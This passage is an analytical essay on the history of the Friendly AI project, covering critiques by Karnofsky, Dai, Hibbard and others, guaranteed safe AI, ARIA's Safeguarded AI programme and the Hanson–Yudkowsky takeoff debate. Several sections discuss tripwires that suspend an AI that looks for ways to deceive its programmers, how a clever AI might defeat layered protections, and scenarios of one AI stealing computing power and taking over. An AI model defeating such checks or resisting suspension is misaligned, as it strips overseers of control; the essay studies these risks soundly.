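Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the danger. He imagined that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for its friendliness. Even then, he thought switching it on would be more than 90 per cent likely to cause a disaster as bad as one from an unfriendly AI.

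He named several ways for this to happen. The programmers might fail to express their values correctly. They might express them correctly, but the values themselves could lead to an unforeseen catastrophe. Or the goal might be fine, but the AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that showed up only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. These concerns rested on his general belief that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and this plan allowed no experiment before the final one.

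Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure, but it isn't absurd. If a design depends on ten independent choices and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11 per cent. His figure also relied on the institute's own claim that even a small error would probably be catastrophic. Goertzel rejected that claim because he thought human values were fairly robust. Someone who agrees with Goertzel has less reason to fear an imperfect specification or to want a proof.

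In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a separate *LessWrong* discussion of the point, one reader replied that failing to try for friendliness would be worse, since it would almost certainly produce an unfriendly AI. This is a fair reply to the 90 per cent figure alone, because a bad chance may still be the best available. Karnofsky's case therefore depended on there being a safer option, and he proposed AI that works as a tool and does not act by itself. Other readers worried that a botched attempt might be worse than none, because an AI with almost the right goal but a flipped sign might keep people alive in terrible conditions.

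Muehlhauser conceded much of the objection in his article. He wrote that nobody could be certain that a specification of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning contains no mistake. He expected friendliness to be harder to specify than security because it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. He summed up MIRI's message as "If we prove it correct, it might work", adding that without a proof it definitely would not. He therefore considered a proof necessary but not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary depends on the argument that errors accumulate over many rewrites, which Karnofsky's objection doesn't address.

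Yudkowsky discussed what to do if a proof turned out to be wrong in the comments under Fox and Sotala's post. He accepted that programmers could build in a tripwire that suspends the AI if, for example, it starts to look for ways to deceive them, and that people could also watch for warning signs that nobody had managed to code. For the tripwire to survive the AI's own rewrites, the AI would have to prefer being suspended and examined in those circumstances, and he considered this a hard open problem. These measures might reveal an unsafe approach in time to abandon it, but he called them "fallback strategies rather than core strategies". He thought it suicidal to fix whatever had set off the alarm and then carry on.

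Another commenter objected that an AI would have to get past every layer of protection, so extra layers must help. If three layers each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand when their failures are independent, but one time in ten when the same trick defeats them all. Yudkowsky's supporters expected a far cleverer mind to find such a trick, though nobody in the exchange could show that it exists.

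Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both wanted to discover a failure before it became irreversible, but they disagreed about whether designers could then repair the system and try again, as the engineers could with their tank.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The idea of proving AI safe returned in 2024 with much wider support. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought several lines of research together under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Steve Omohundro. Omohundro had called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety in *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), a page on his website, Self-Aware Systems.

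A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not. For the water tank, the world model contains the rates at which water enters and leaves, the specification sets limits of 20 and 90 litres, and the verifier checks the argument about successive minutes.

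Friendly AI was supposed to maximise a utility function, whereas a system in this scheme can fully satisfy its safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues require this so that the system has no reason to keep optimising once it has met the specification. They grade specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are level 3. A project can therefore prove something useful without first solving the problem that CEV was meant to solve.

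Dalrymple and colleagues also answer several objections, including Goertzel's about physics. They argue that current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can forbid moving the system outside them. But they concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

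Another objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. One reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step. If a system provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model, it does so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. This bound shrinks as *n* grows, as in the calculation that led Yudkowsky to want proofs. The real system may do much better than the bound, because a wrong model need not lead to harm, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

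Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This shows at most that the AI could have such a model, but people also need one they can check. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They propose describing a set of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them. But if that set is very broad, few useful actions may be provably safe. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

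They offer less on the specification itself. They accept that a measure which normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for that measure, so a specification may have to be very accurate. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. Their examples show how much work remains. For translating a program between computer languages, the specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the new one has no security holes of certain listed kinds. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which is still written in English rather than a formal language.

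### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple took these ideas to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The original plan was to use advanced AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check the AI's actions against a specification.

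The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped a competition to fund specialised machine learning. Ordinary AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in the revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

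Cybersecurity suits proof better than friendliness does, because the behaviour of code is much easier to specify. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites an earlier American military programme in which verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. But its claims cover only attacks that work purely by sending data to a machine, and exclude those that rely on deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or information leaked through physical effects such as power consumption. By the estimates it cites, purely digital attacks account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

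The call also allows for incomplete specifications and for assumptions that may fail in practice. Each funded team therefore works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Karnofsky found this kind of feedback loop missing from the institute's plan. It is possible here because a broken component would not cause a global catastrophe. By October 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page listed eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

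### When proofs became cheap

Until recently, a strong objection to the approach was that proofs took too much work to write. According to ARIA's call, seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years to verify, though it has only 9,300 lines of code. In a 2025 benchmark, AI models had to write programs with proofs for 12,504 formal specifications, and they succeeded on 27 to 82 per cent of them, depending on the programming language. In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

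With machine checking, nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because a small program checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can be enough for this. Such a check would very likely have caught the mistake in Boldyreva's four-page proof. Dai feared both that the proof would be wrong and that the definition of safety would be wrong. Machine-checked proofs that are easy to produce largely remove the first fear.

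It also supports Yudkowsky's hope that an AI could one day prove its own rewrites correct, though making proofs easier to produce does not remove the Löbian obstacle.

Famous theorems were an easier case than safety because mathematicians had agreed on what the conjectures meant long before AI proved them, and because their truth does not depend on how boilers or human cells behave or what people will do next. The benchmark also supplied the specifications. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to be safe in the world. Ammann reaches the same conclusion about her programme, writing that as proof scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

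Proofs that are easy to produce can still help people write better specifications. The engineers with the water tank could ask an AI whether a controller that never opens the inlet meets their specification, and a proof that it does would expose their mistake. The designer of the operating system could have discovered that his formula was true of everything in the same way. In both cases someone has to ask the question and recognise the answer as bad, which is much easier for a tank than for a whole society. ARIA is now funding tools for finding hidden assumptions and awkward cases in specifications, and research on how people who disagree can decide which risks are acceptable.

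## Could the theory be finished before others built the machines?

Even a sound proof about the right specification would be useless if someone else had already built a superhuman AI without it. The Singularity Institute therefore had to finish its theory in time, and then either build the first AGI itself or persuade whoever built it to use the theory. Several critics thought it would not manage to do either.

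### How much time there seemed to be

At first the institute expected to finish quickly. In October 2000 it wrote that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage along with a 1999 message in which Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI and 2006 as the most optimistic date for his own project. He was in a hurry because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. In 2002 he changed his mind about taking risks to get there first, which lengthened his own schedule without delaying other developers.

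The critics disagreed about timing. In 2011 Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50 per cent, and he later told TIME that he had first made this prediction more than two decades earlier. Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away, according to notes by the research group AI Impacts. He saw little reason to spend much on the problem yet, because useful work on a technology's dangers usually starts from concrete designs. Legg also thought safety research needed a concrete design, even though he expected AGI within a couple of decades, so this criticism did not depend on a particular date.

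### Rivals with more money

Hibbard thought the institute was wrong about who would choose the values of the first powerful AIs. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any AI regulations the US Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He also thought regulation was unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle friendliness well. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that companies and governments would make the choice, because the most powerful AIs would run on their $5 billion computers rather than on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. They would give the AIs their own values, which meant profit for companies and political and military power for governments. Hibbard thought only a broad public movement could force them to do otherwise, by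 winning regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

In his 2005 critique, Hibbard added that he could hardly imagine the institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they carried on. He cited George Davida, a Milwaukee computer scientist who received a similar threat after trying to patent an encryption device in 1977. But Hibbard also noted that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress such research, which weakens the precedent.

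Hibbard also found a gap in coherent extrapolated volition. If humanity's extrapolated wishes did not agree, the AI would decline to go ahead, but another team could still build a superintelligence by some other method. The institute might then turn to politics to stop that team. Hibbard thought it would probably lose, because voters would by then be getting enormous benefits from intelligent machines.

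He was right about the money, as the leading developers now train their models in data centres that cost well over $5 billion. His list of likely winners was less accurate. Of the five, only Google builds a leading model itself, though Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's growth. OpenAI and Anthropic started small and became leading developers by using methods that improve with more computing power and raising money from investors to buy that power. The institute's plan did not include using such methods or raising money this way.

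### Legg's scenario for the early 2020s

Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence is or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected any abstract analysis of its safety to be shaky. In a 2009 blog post, which *2009 Shane Legg Funding Safe AGI* quotes, he wrote that "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" was almost certain to fail. He proposed an organisation that would work like a venture capital firm for AGI, backing several promising teams, dropping those that made no progress, and developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, everyone would focus on making its design as safe as possible. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

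*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last slide of a talk that Legg gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on Halloween 2009. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a petaflop, or 10^15 calculations a second. He also assumed that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, a type of neural network with many layers, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop, and a nearly human-level program might suddenly become superhuman. Legg's final point was that there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

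Wood considered two responses. One was to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, but he thought this would be very hard because the researchers worked independently in many countries. The other was to find reasons to believe AGI would take longer, which he called reckless.

Much of the scenario came true. The first exaflop supercomputer opened in 2022, neural networks with many layers had become the dominant method, and nobody had a practical theory of Friendly AI. Legg was wrong about the route, since the leading systems learned mainly by predicting text and did not copy the brain's reward system.

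His chicken-and-egg argument has also aged well, because a theorist in 2009 could not have analysed the language models of 2022. But it shows only that early theory was hard, not that waiting was safe. One of Wood's readers drew the unwelcome conclusion that people could probably create a Friendly AI only after they understood AGI, which might be too late.

### Ten per cent against sixteen

In 2013 Fox and Sotala asked what the institute should do if it was likely to lose the race to build AGI. They described its plan as developing a perfect theory and then turning it into a working AGI before anyone else built one. The institute led in the theory because almost nobody else was working on it, but it had no lead in building anything. The designs that outsiders could inspect, such as Goertzel's OpenCog, were big, messy heuristic AGIs, which use methods that work in practice without a theory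 that guarantees how they behave. A team that accepted such methods and ignored safety would build AGI first.

People at the institute replied that nobody could add safety to a finished system, so research on friendliness would also settle basic questions about how to design an AGI. They said everyone else would be working from hopelessly misguided principles and would succeed only when computers became fast enough for something close to brute force.

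Fox and Sotala answered with the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI cannot run on any computer, but researchers had built scaled-down versions, one of which could learn noughts and crosses and simple computer games. An AGI based on the institute's theory would need similar shortcuts, and a proof about the ideal design would not cover them. Even the institute would therefore need safety measures for imperfect systems.

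They then compared two strategies, one with a 10 per cent chance of achieving full safety and the other with a 40 per cent chance of achieving a method that is 40 per cent safe. If "40 per cent safe" means a 40 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the first strategy gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of avoiding it and the second gives a 16 per cent chance (0.40 × 0.40). The figures were only illustrations. With the other numbers unchanged, the second strategy is better whenever the imperfect method is more than 25 per cent safe.

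Yudkowsky replied that the imperfect method would be about 0 per cent safe, so the second product would be about zero too. The theory would then be the better bet even with a 1 per cent chance of success. He said he had seen many heuristic safety ideas that their inventors seemed to think had a 40 per cent chance of working, but none that would work. He did not know how to make "a self-modifying heuristic soup in the process of going FOOM" friendly, and he thought his critics did not realise that they didn't know either. He conceded that he might one day discover a safety method simple enough to work on a system that wasn't designed for it, but compared this to making Google Maps play chess with its route-finding algorithm. He advised anyone who hoped for such a method to pick one subproblem and solve it in a way they could check.

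This reply assumes a hard takeoff. Fox and Sotala had already accepted that if a hard takeoff were certain to follow the first AGI very soon, pursuing the theory could be right even with little chance of success. They doubted that anyone could know this, and remarked that an intuitive "99 per cent" really means about 70. Even at 70 per cent, the result is close. If a heuristic AGI has that chance of causing an immediate disaster, no safety method for it can be more than 30 per cent safe, and 40 per cent of 30 is 12. If takeoff is slower, people could test early AGIs or use them to help with safety research, and the second strategy would do better.

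The comparison also depends on what the 10 per cent includes. If it is only the chance of completing the theory, it has to be multiplied by the chance of building an AGI from that theory before a rival builds one without it. If that second chance is one in five, the first strategy's chance of success falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Yudkowsky did not discuss who would finish first in his reply.

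Fox and Sotala wanted someone to work on both approaches at once, and did not want the institute to abandon its theory. They conceded that the people building heuristic AGIs might be better placed to make them safe. They thought that in that case the institute should at least offer those builders whatever it had learned.

### Whether trying would make things worse

Wei Dai had already questioned whether the theory itself was likely to succeed. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, Dai (2011) thought the chance of building a Friendly AI was low even with unlimited money, and the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly one, or helping to build one, was high. He argued that humans seemed barely intelligent enough to build any superintelligence, so it would be a surprising coincidence if they were also intelligent enough to build a safe one.

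A commenter objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, so a less able civilisation can achieve the same results more slowly. Dai answered that he was considering a period of at most a century. This is a good answer if there is a race, because the slower team would lose.

Dai proposed instead producing more geniuses, by cloning or embryo selection, and trying to delay AI until they had grown up. Yudkowsky had considered enhancing human intelligence first in his 2006 chapter but decided against it, though without much confidence. He argued that AI might be easier to build than greatly enhanced humans, much as a jumbo jet might be easier to build than a bird inflated to the same size, and that waiting for the enhanced humans could then be fatal.

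In the comments, Dai listed ways that trying to build a Friendly AI could do harm. The attempt might spur competitors on, its ideas and code might leak to less careful builders, and the institute could hardly campaign against AI while building one. Yudkowsky had given some reason to worry about leaks. According to *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, a discussion from the same year, he had told an audience that most of what you need to know to build a Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI.

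Carl Shulman, a researcher sympathetic to the institute, thought a small team could manage the danger by demanding very high standards of proof and abandoning any design it could not show to be safe. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai replied that a Friendly AI design would contain answers to many philosophical questions, and that philosophers have almost never settled such a question. He worried less that Yudkowsky would fail to find answers than that he would find wrong ones and believe them. Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once the confusion was gone. He did not think other philosophers' failures were much evidence about his own chances, because he worked so differently from them.

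Another participant doubted that anyone had to answer these questions before building an AGI, because if the machine left people in control, they could go on thinking about ethics afterwards. Dai responded that he expected AI to advance in spurts, each with a new kind of architecture, and that safety research could not get far ahead because it depends on the architecture. After each spurt, careful builders would have to stop and work out new safety methods while their rivals went ahead. This is a problem for Fox and Sotala too, because even imperfect safety measures would have to be ready before rivals built their machines, and this would be true for every new type of system.

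In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argued that a small team could never be confident enough in its AI to justify switching it on, so the old plan was pointless if the team held back and reckless if it did not. He also blamed the plan for inspiring DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. One commenter, who described the reply as about a quarter devil's advocacy, answered that talks and warnings had drawn people to AGI, and that the institute could have given those without planning to build anything. This seems right in the case of Legg, who first heard of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky, but DeepMind took a very different technical approach and had little reason to fear that the institute would build AGI first.

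### MIRI's course after 2014

At the October 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser said that a mixture of machine-learning methods was the fastest route to AGI. If he was right, the safest kind of design would probably not come first. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Amodei asked about a likely case in which Google used neural networks to build a general visual system within ten or twenty years. He wanted to know whether that system could go into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with using it as a component, but much gloomier about trying to add friendliness to a whole system that someone else had built. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a project they could add it.

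If Yudkowsky was right, MIRI needed the people building machine-learning systems to be slow or willing to start over, and they were neither. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the next decade companies applied the same approach to games and then to language, largely by training bigger networks on more data.

MIRI first made its goal smaller. According to a comment under *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, by about 2016 MIRI was moving away from an AI that would carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes and towards one that would perform a single "pivotal act", such as preventing anyone from building a hostile superintelligence.

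In 2017 MIRI also began a new line of research, most of which it kept secret. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes this as a search for foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn through many small adjustments. Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders cannot tell either, because most of the work is unpublished.

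Soares wrote that MIRI dropped its approach partly because the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Hibbard, Legg, and Fox and Sotala had all predicted that it would be too slow. But Shulman was right that such a team could stop. A participant in the 2025 discussion pointed out that MIRI saw its approach was not working and gave it up.

MIRI then turned to politics. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. But the release of ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI had therefore pursued three aims since 2023: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad audience, and research. Bourgon expected the first two to matter more than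 the third. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called for a halt lasting "a very long time", and the following month Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gave the objective as "Shut it Down".

Later that year a member of MIRI's communications team answered a question from the forum user Roko about what the organisation was doing. They said it had a new team for technical research on governance, did some work in Washington within the limits on charities, and did much less alignment research than before. At the end of 2025 a commenter on Dai's post said MIRI was still working for an international ban.

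### Whether the call for a halt concedes the point

In Fox and Sotala's terms, MIRI now puts both products near zero. In 2013 Yudkowsky already thought an AI with imperfect safety measures would almost certainly be fatal. MIRI now also thinks nobody will finish a better theory in time. If both are true, the remaining option is to stop anyone from building the machine. The call for a halt therefore follows from Yudkowsky's 2013 view only when combined with the critics' point about time.

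In 2001 Yudkowsky expected regulation by one legislature to be unworkable, but MIRI now wants an agreement among the world's major governments. MIRI thereby concedes Hibbard's original point that politics could not be skipped, though he wanted regulation to shape the values of powerful AIs rather than to prevent them. MIRI has also come close to Dai's 2011 proposal. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under Bourgon's update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability, but should first enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

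A halt would also face a race problem. It would have to last for decades if uploading takes that long, and one powerful country that kept building AI could defeat it. Hibbard's warning about voters who enjoy the benefits of AI applies here too. Bourgon claimed only "a glimmer of hope". One reader of his update thought the change would probably do net harm, because MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

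Fox and Sotala's main recommendation is the one that MIRI has not accepted. When MIRI gave up its own project in 2020, its leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from others. They may be right, but MIRI's failure to finish in time is not evidence that they are, because a theory can take too long to finish whether or not cruder methods work.

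## Would one AI overtake the rest of the world, or would many advance together?

The Singularity Institute cared so much about the race because it expected the first self-improving AI to far outpace every rival. Hanson thought this expectation was the weakest step in its argument. If AI improved across the whole economy, as earlier technologies had, no single machine would determine the future, and much less would depend on proving one machine's goals safe before anyone switched it on.

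After their 2008 blog debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the question again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky argued his side in a 2013 technical report, and Hanson added another post in 2014. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and make growth much faster. In a 1998 paper, Hanson had predicted a world economy with a doubling time between a month and a year. But Hanson expected all the machines and their owners to grow together, while Yudkowsky expected the growth to happen inside one project, which the debaters pictured as a brain in a box in a basement.

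### Hanson's argument from economic history

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which claims to have found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to keep the tools secret, let them improve in a closed loop, and emerge only when it is ready to take over the world economy. Hanson asked whether a sensible investor would fund UberTool, and thought the institute's plan had the same structure.

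His next example was a real one, Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. Engelbart's laboratory produced the mouse and much else, but other people turned these inventions into products, and the benefits spread to everyone. Hanson explained that a tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Economic growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and no single farm or factory outgrew the rest of the world either time.

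He expected AI designs to converge for the same reason. New technologies start out in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settle on whatever works. Once AIs resembled one another, their builders could share parts and improvements.

In 2011 Hanson parodied the idea that one AI could overtake the world by imagining a theory of "betterness". Whoever discovers the theory uses it to become better at everything, including theories of betterness, and soon surpasses everyone else. Nobody expects such a theory, because being better consists of many unrelated things, and Hanson suspected that the same was true of intelligence.

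### Yudkowsky's argument for a local takeoff

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (December 2008), Yudkowsky wrote that at some point in its development, an AI becomes able to keep making large improvements to itself, each of which helps with the next. He placed this point at or before the stage where an AI could write its own textbooks on AI.

He thought such improvements would be hard to pass on. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, they in effect think in different languages, even if the same programmers built both to the same design. Selling another AI a change to one's own source code would be at least as hard as sharing those concepts. The improvements, and the further gains that build on them, would therefore stay with the AI that made them.

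Yudkowsky also argued that a takeoff, if it happened at all, would probably look fast to people. A two-gigahertz processor carries out about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century, which he considered a narrow range. This calculation includes only the AI's own computing steps. If the AI has to wait for training runs, experiments or new chips, those delays determine the speed of the takeoff.

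Yudkowsky wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would support his argument just as well as one lasting a week. Hanson answered in the comments that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult but has been done before. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of the others, which a slow start would not settle.

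One reader pointed out that software had been improving software for decades. A program that learns to speed up its own loops gets faster once and then stops improving. He expected machines to gradually take over more of the work of improving machines, while people continued to review the code for a long time. This fairly describes how programmers have used AI in the 2020s.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

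Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to reduce the disagreement to a single quantity, an AI's return on reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get better algorithms, faster chips or more computers, which then let it do more thinking. The return is the size of that increase.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Each neutron leads to an average of *k* neutrons in the next round. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. The same arithmetic applies if each unit of improvement in an AI makes *k* further units possible. Starting from one unit, the total approaches two if *k* is 0.5 and ten if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone adds about 117 units.

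The length of each round matters as much as *k*. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have stopped. If the undelayed neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In an AI, rewriting software is a short round and building a chip factory is a long one. The case Yudkowsky considered dangerous was an AI whose short rounds alone gave a *k* well above 1.

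He described three possible outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Suppose that *w* units of thinking yield an improvement of only log(*w*). An AI with 1,000 units gains about 6.91, and if it adds that gain to its effort and tries again, the result is still only about 6.91.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as in the world economy. Growth gets faster as AIs do more of the work, but any one AI is small compared with everyone else. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description.
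- In an "intelligence explosion", the first AI to earn a lasting return on reinvestment rewrites its software, buys or steals far more computing power, and is soon designing molecular machines.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so producing more intelligence did not become drastically harder. He thought economic history was a poor guide because people invented farming, science and computers but could not use the profits to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could.

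This explains why growth might accelerate, but not why it would stay in one place. Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge does not pull further and further ahead, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their useful genes never reached the chimpanzees. So the outcome depends on whether advances spread between AI projects, as knowledge spreads between countries, or stay within one project, as genes stay within a species.

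The answer also depends on how fast the projects improve. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is seven days ahead. The leader is about 1 per cent better if ability doubles once a year, but 128 times better if it doubles every day. Fast enough improvement can therefore produce a single winner even among similar projects, and this was Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting one. He also pointed to the variety of AI designs, but granted that Hanson had a good argument for why that might change.

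Yudkowsky's report gives no estimate of *k* for any AI. He presented it as an open problem and asked both sides to write down their return curves, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. The evolutionary argument is fairly weak, since natural selection works very differently from engineering. But none of Hanson's examples involves a technology that does the inventing, which is the gap Yudkowsky identified.

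### Scoring the predictions

While arguing about takeoff, Yudkowsky and Hanson also made smaller predictions that others could check much sooner. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn went through about 700 pages of the debate and scored these predictions.

| Claim | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering facts by hand, as the Cyc project does, is a promising route to AI | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
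| Programmed AI will come before emulations of scanned human brains | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AI systems will easily share what they have learned | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI project will help the others | Mostly no | Yes | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Yes | No | Hanson |
| A good design can do without most accumulated human knowledge | Yes | No | Too unclear to call |
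| A handful of deep insights would lift AI to human level | Yes, about ten | No, many small ones | Depends on the reading |

Cyc is a database of statements such as "Bob works as an engineer", with a program that reasons about them. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all its English words with random symbols to test what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well after such a change, but he thought Cyc would understand nothing except a little mathematics. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format. He had also made a worse mistake, which 1a3orn did not score. He had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would come well before AIs able to learn from ordinary human writing, but language models learned from such writing without needing Cyc.

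The prediction about brain emulation counts for less, because both men were very uncertain about dates.

The verdict on shared learning was the most controversial. 1a3orn pointed out that nearly everyone now uses neural networks, mostly transformers. Engineers routinely build new systems on top of networks that others have trained, and can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their internal numbers. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, several readers gave this point to Yudkowsky. Averaging usually requires networks that started out the same. Nobody can simply copy a fact from one model into another that was trained separately, and companies mostly train each new model from scratch. Others replied that hobbyists were already improving small open models by training them on the answers of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

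In the local takeoff that Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes, it is easier for each AI to learn separately from a large downloaded dataset than for AIs to trade what they have learned. He was largely right, and companies ended up using this method. But it did not keep progress local. Many companies could download much the same text, so knowledge spread between projects without the AIs having to understand one another.

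1a3orn thought Hanson was entirely right about the transfer of improvements, because a better transformer helps with speech, images and language. One reader suspected that this misread Yudkowsky, whose claim was about changes an AI makes to itself. In 2023, people were still making nearly all the changes. But Yudkowsky based his claim on the variety of designs he saw around him, and most of that variety has gone.

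Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. According to 1a3orn, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and this growth was nearly always essential to their improvement. One reader objected that researchers in 2008 would have got a long way with their existing machines if they had been sent the key later papers, and that modern chips without the papers would have been less useful. Another noted that algorithms were by then improving faster than computing power was growing. These are good reasons to think algorithms matter, but they don't establish Yudkowsky's much stronger claim that huge amounts of computing power were unnecessary.

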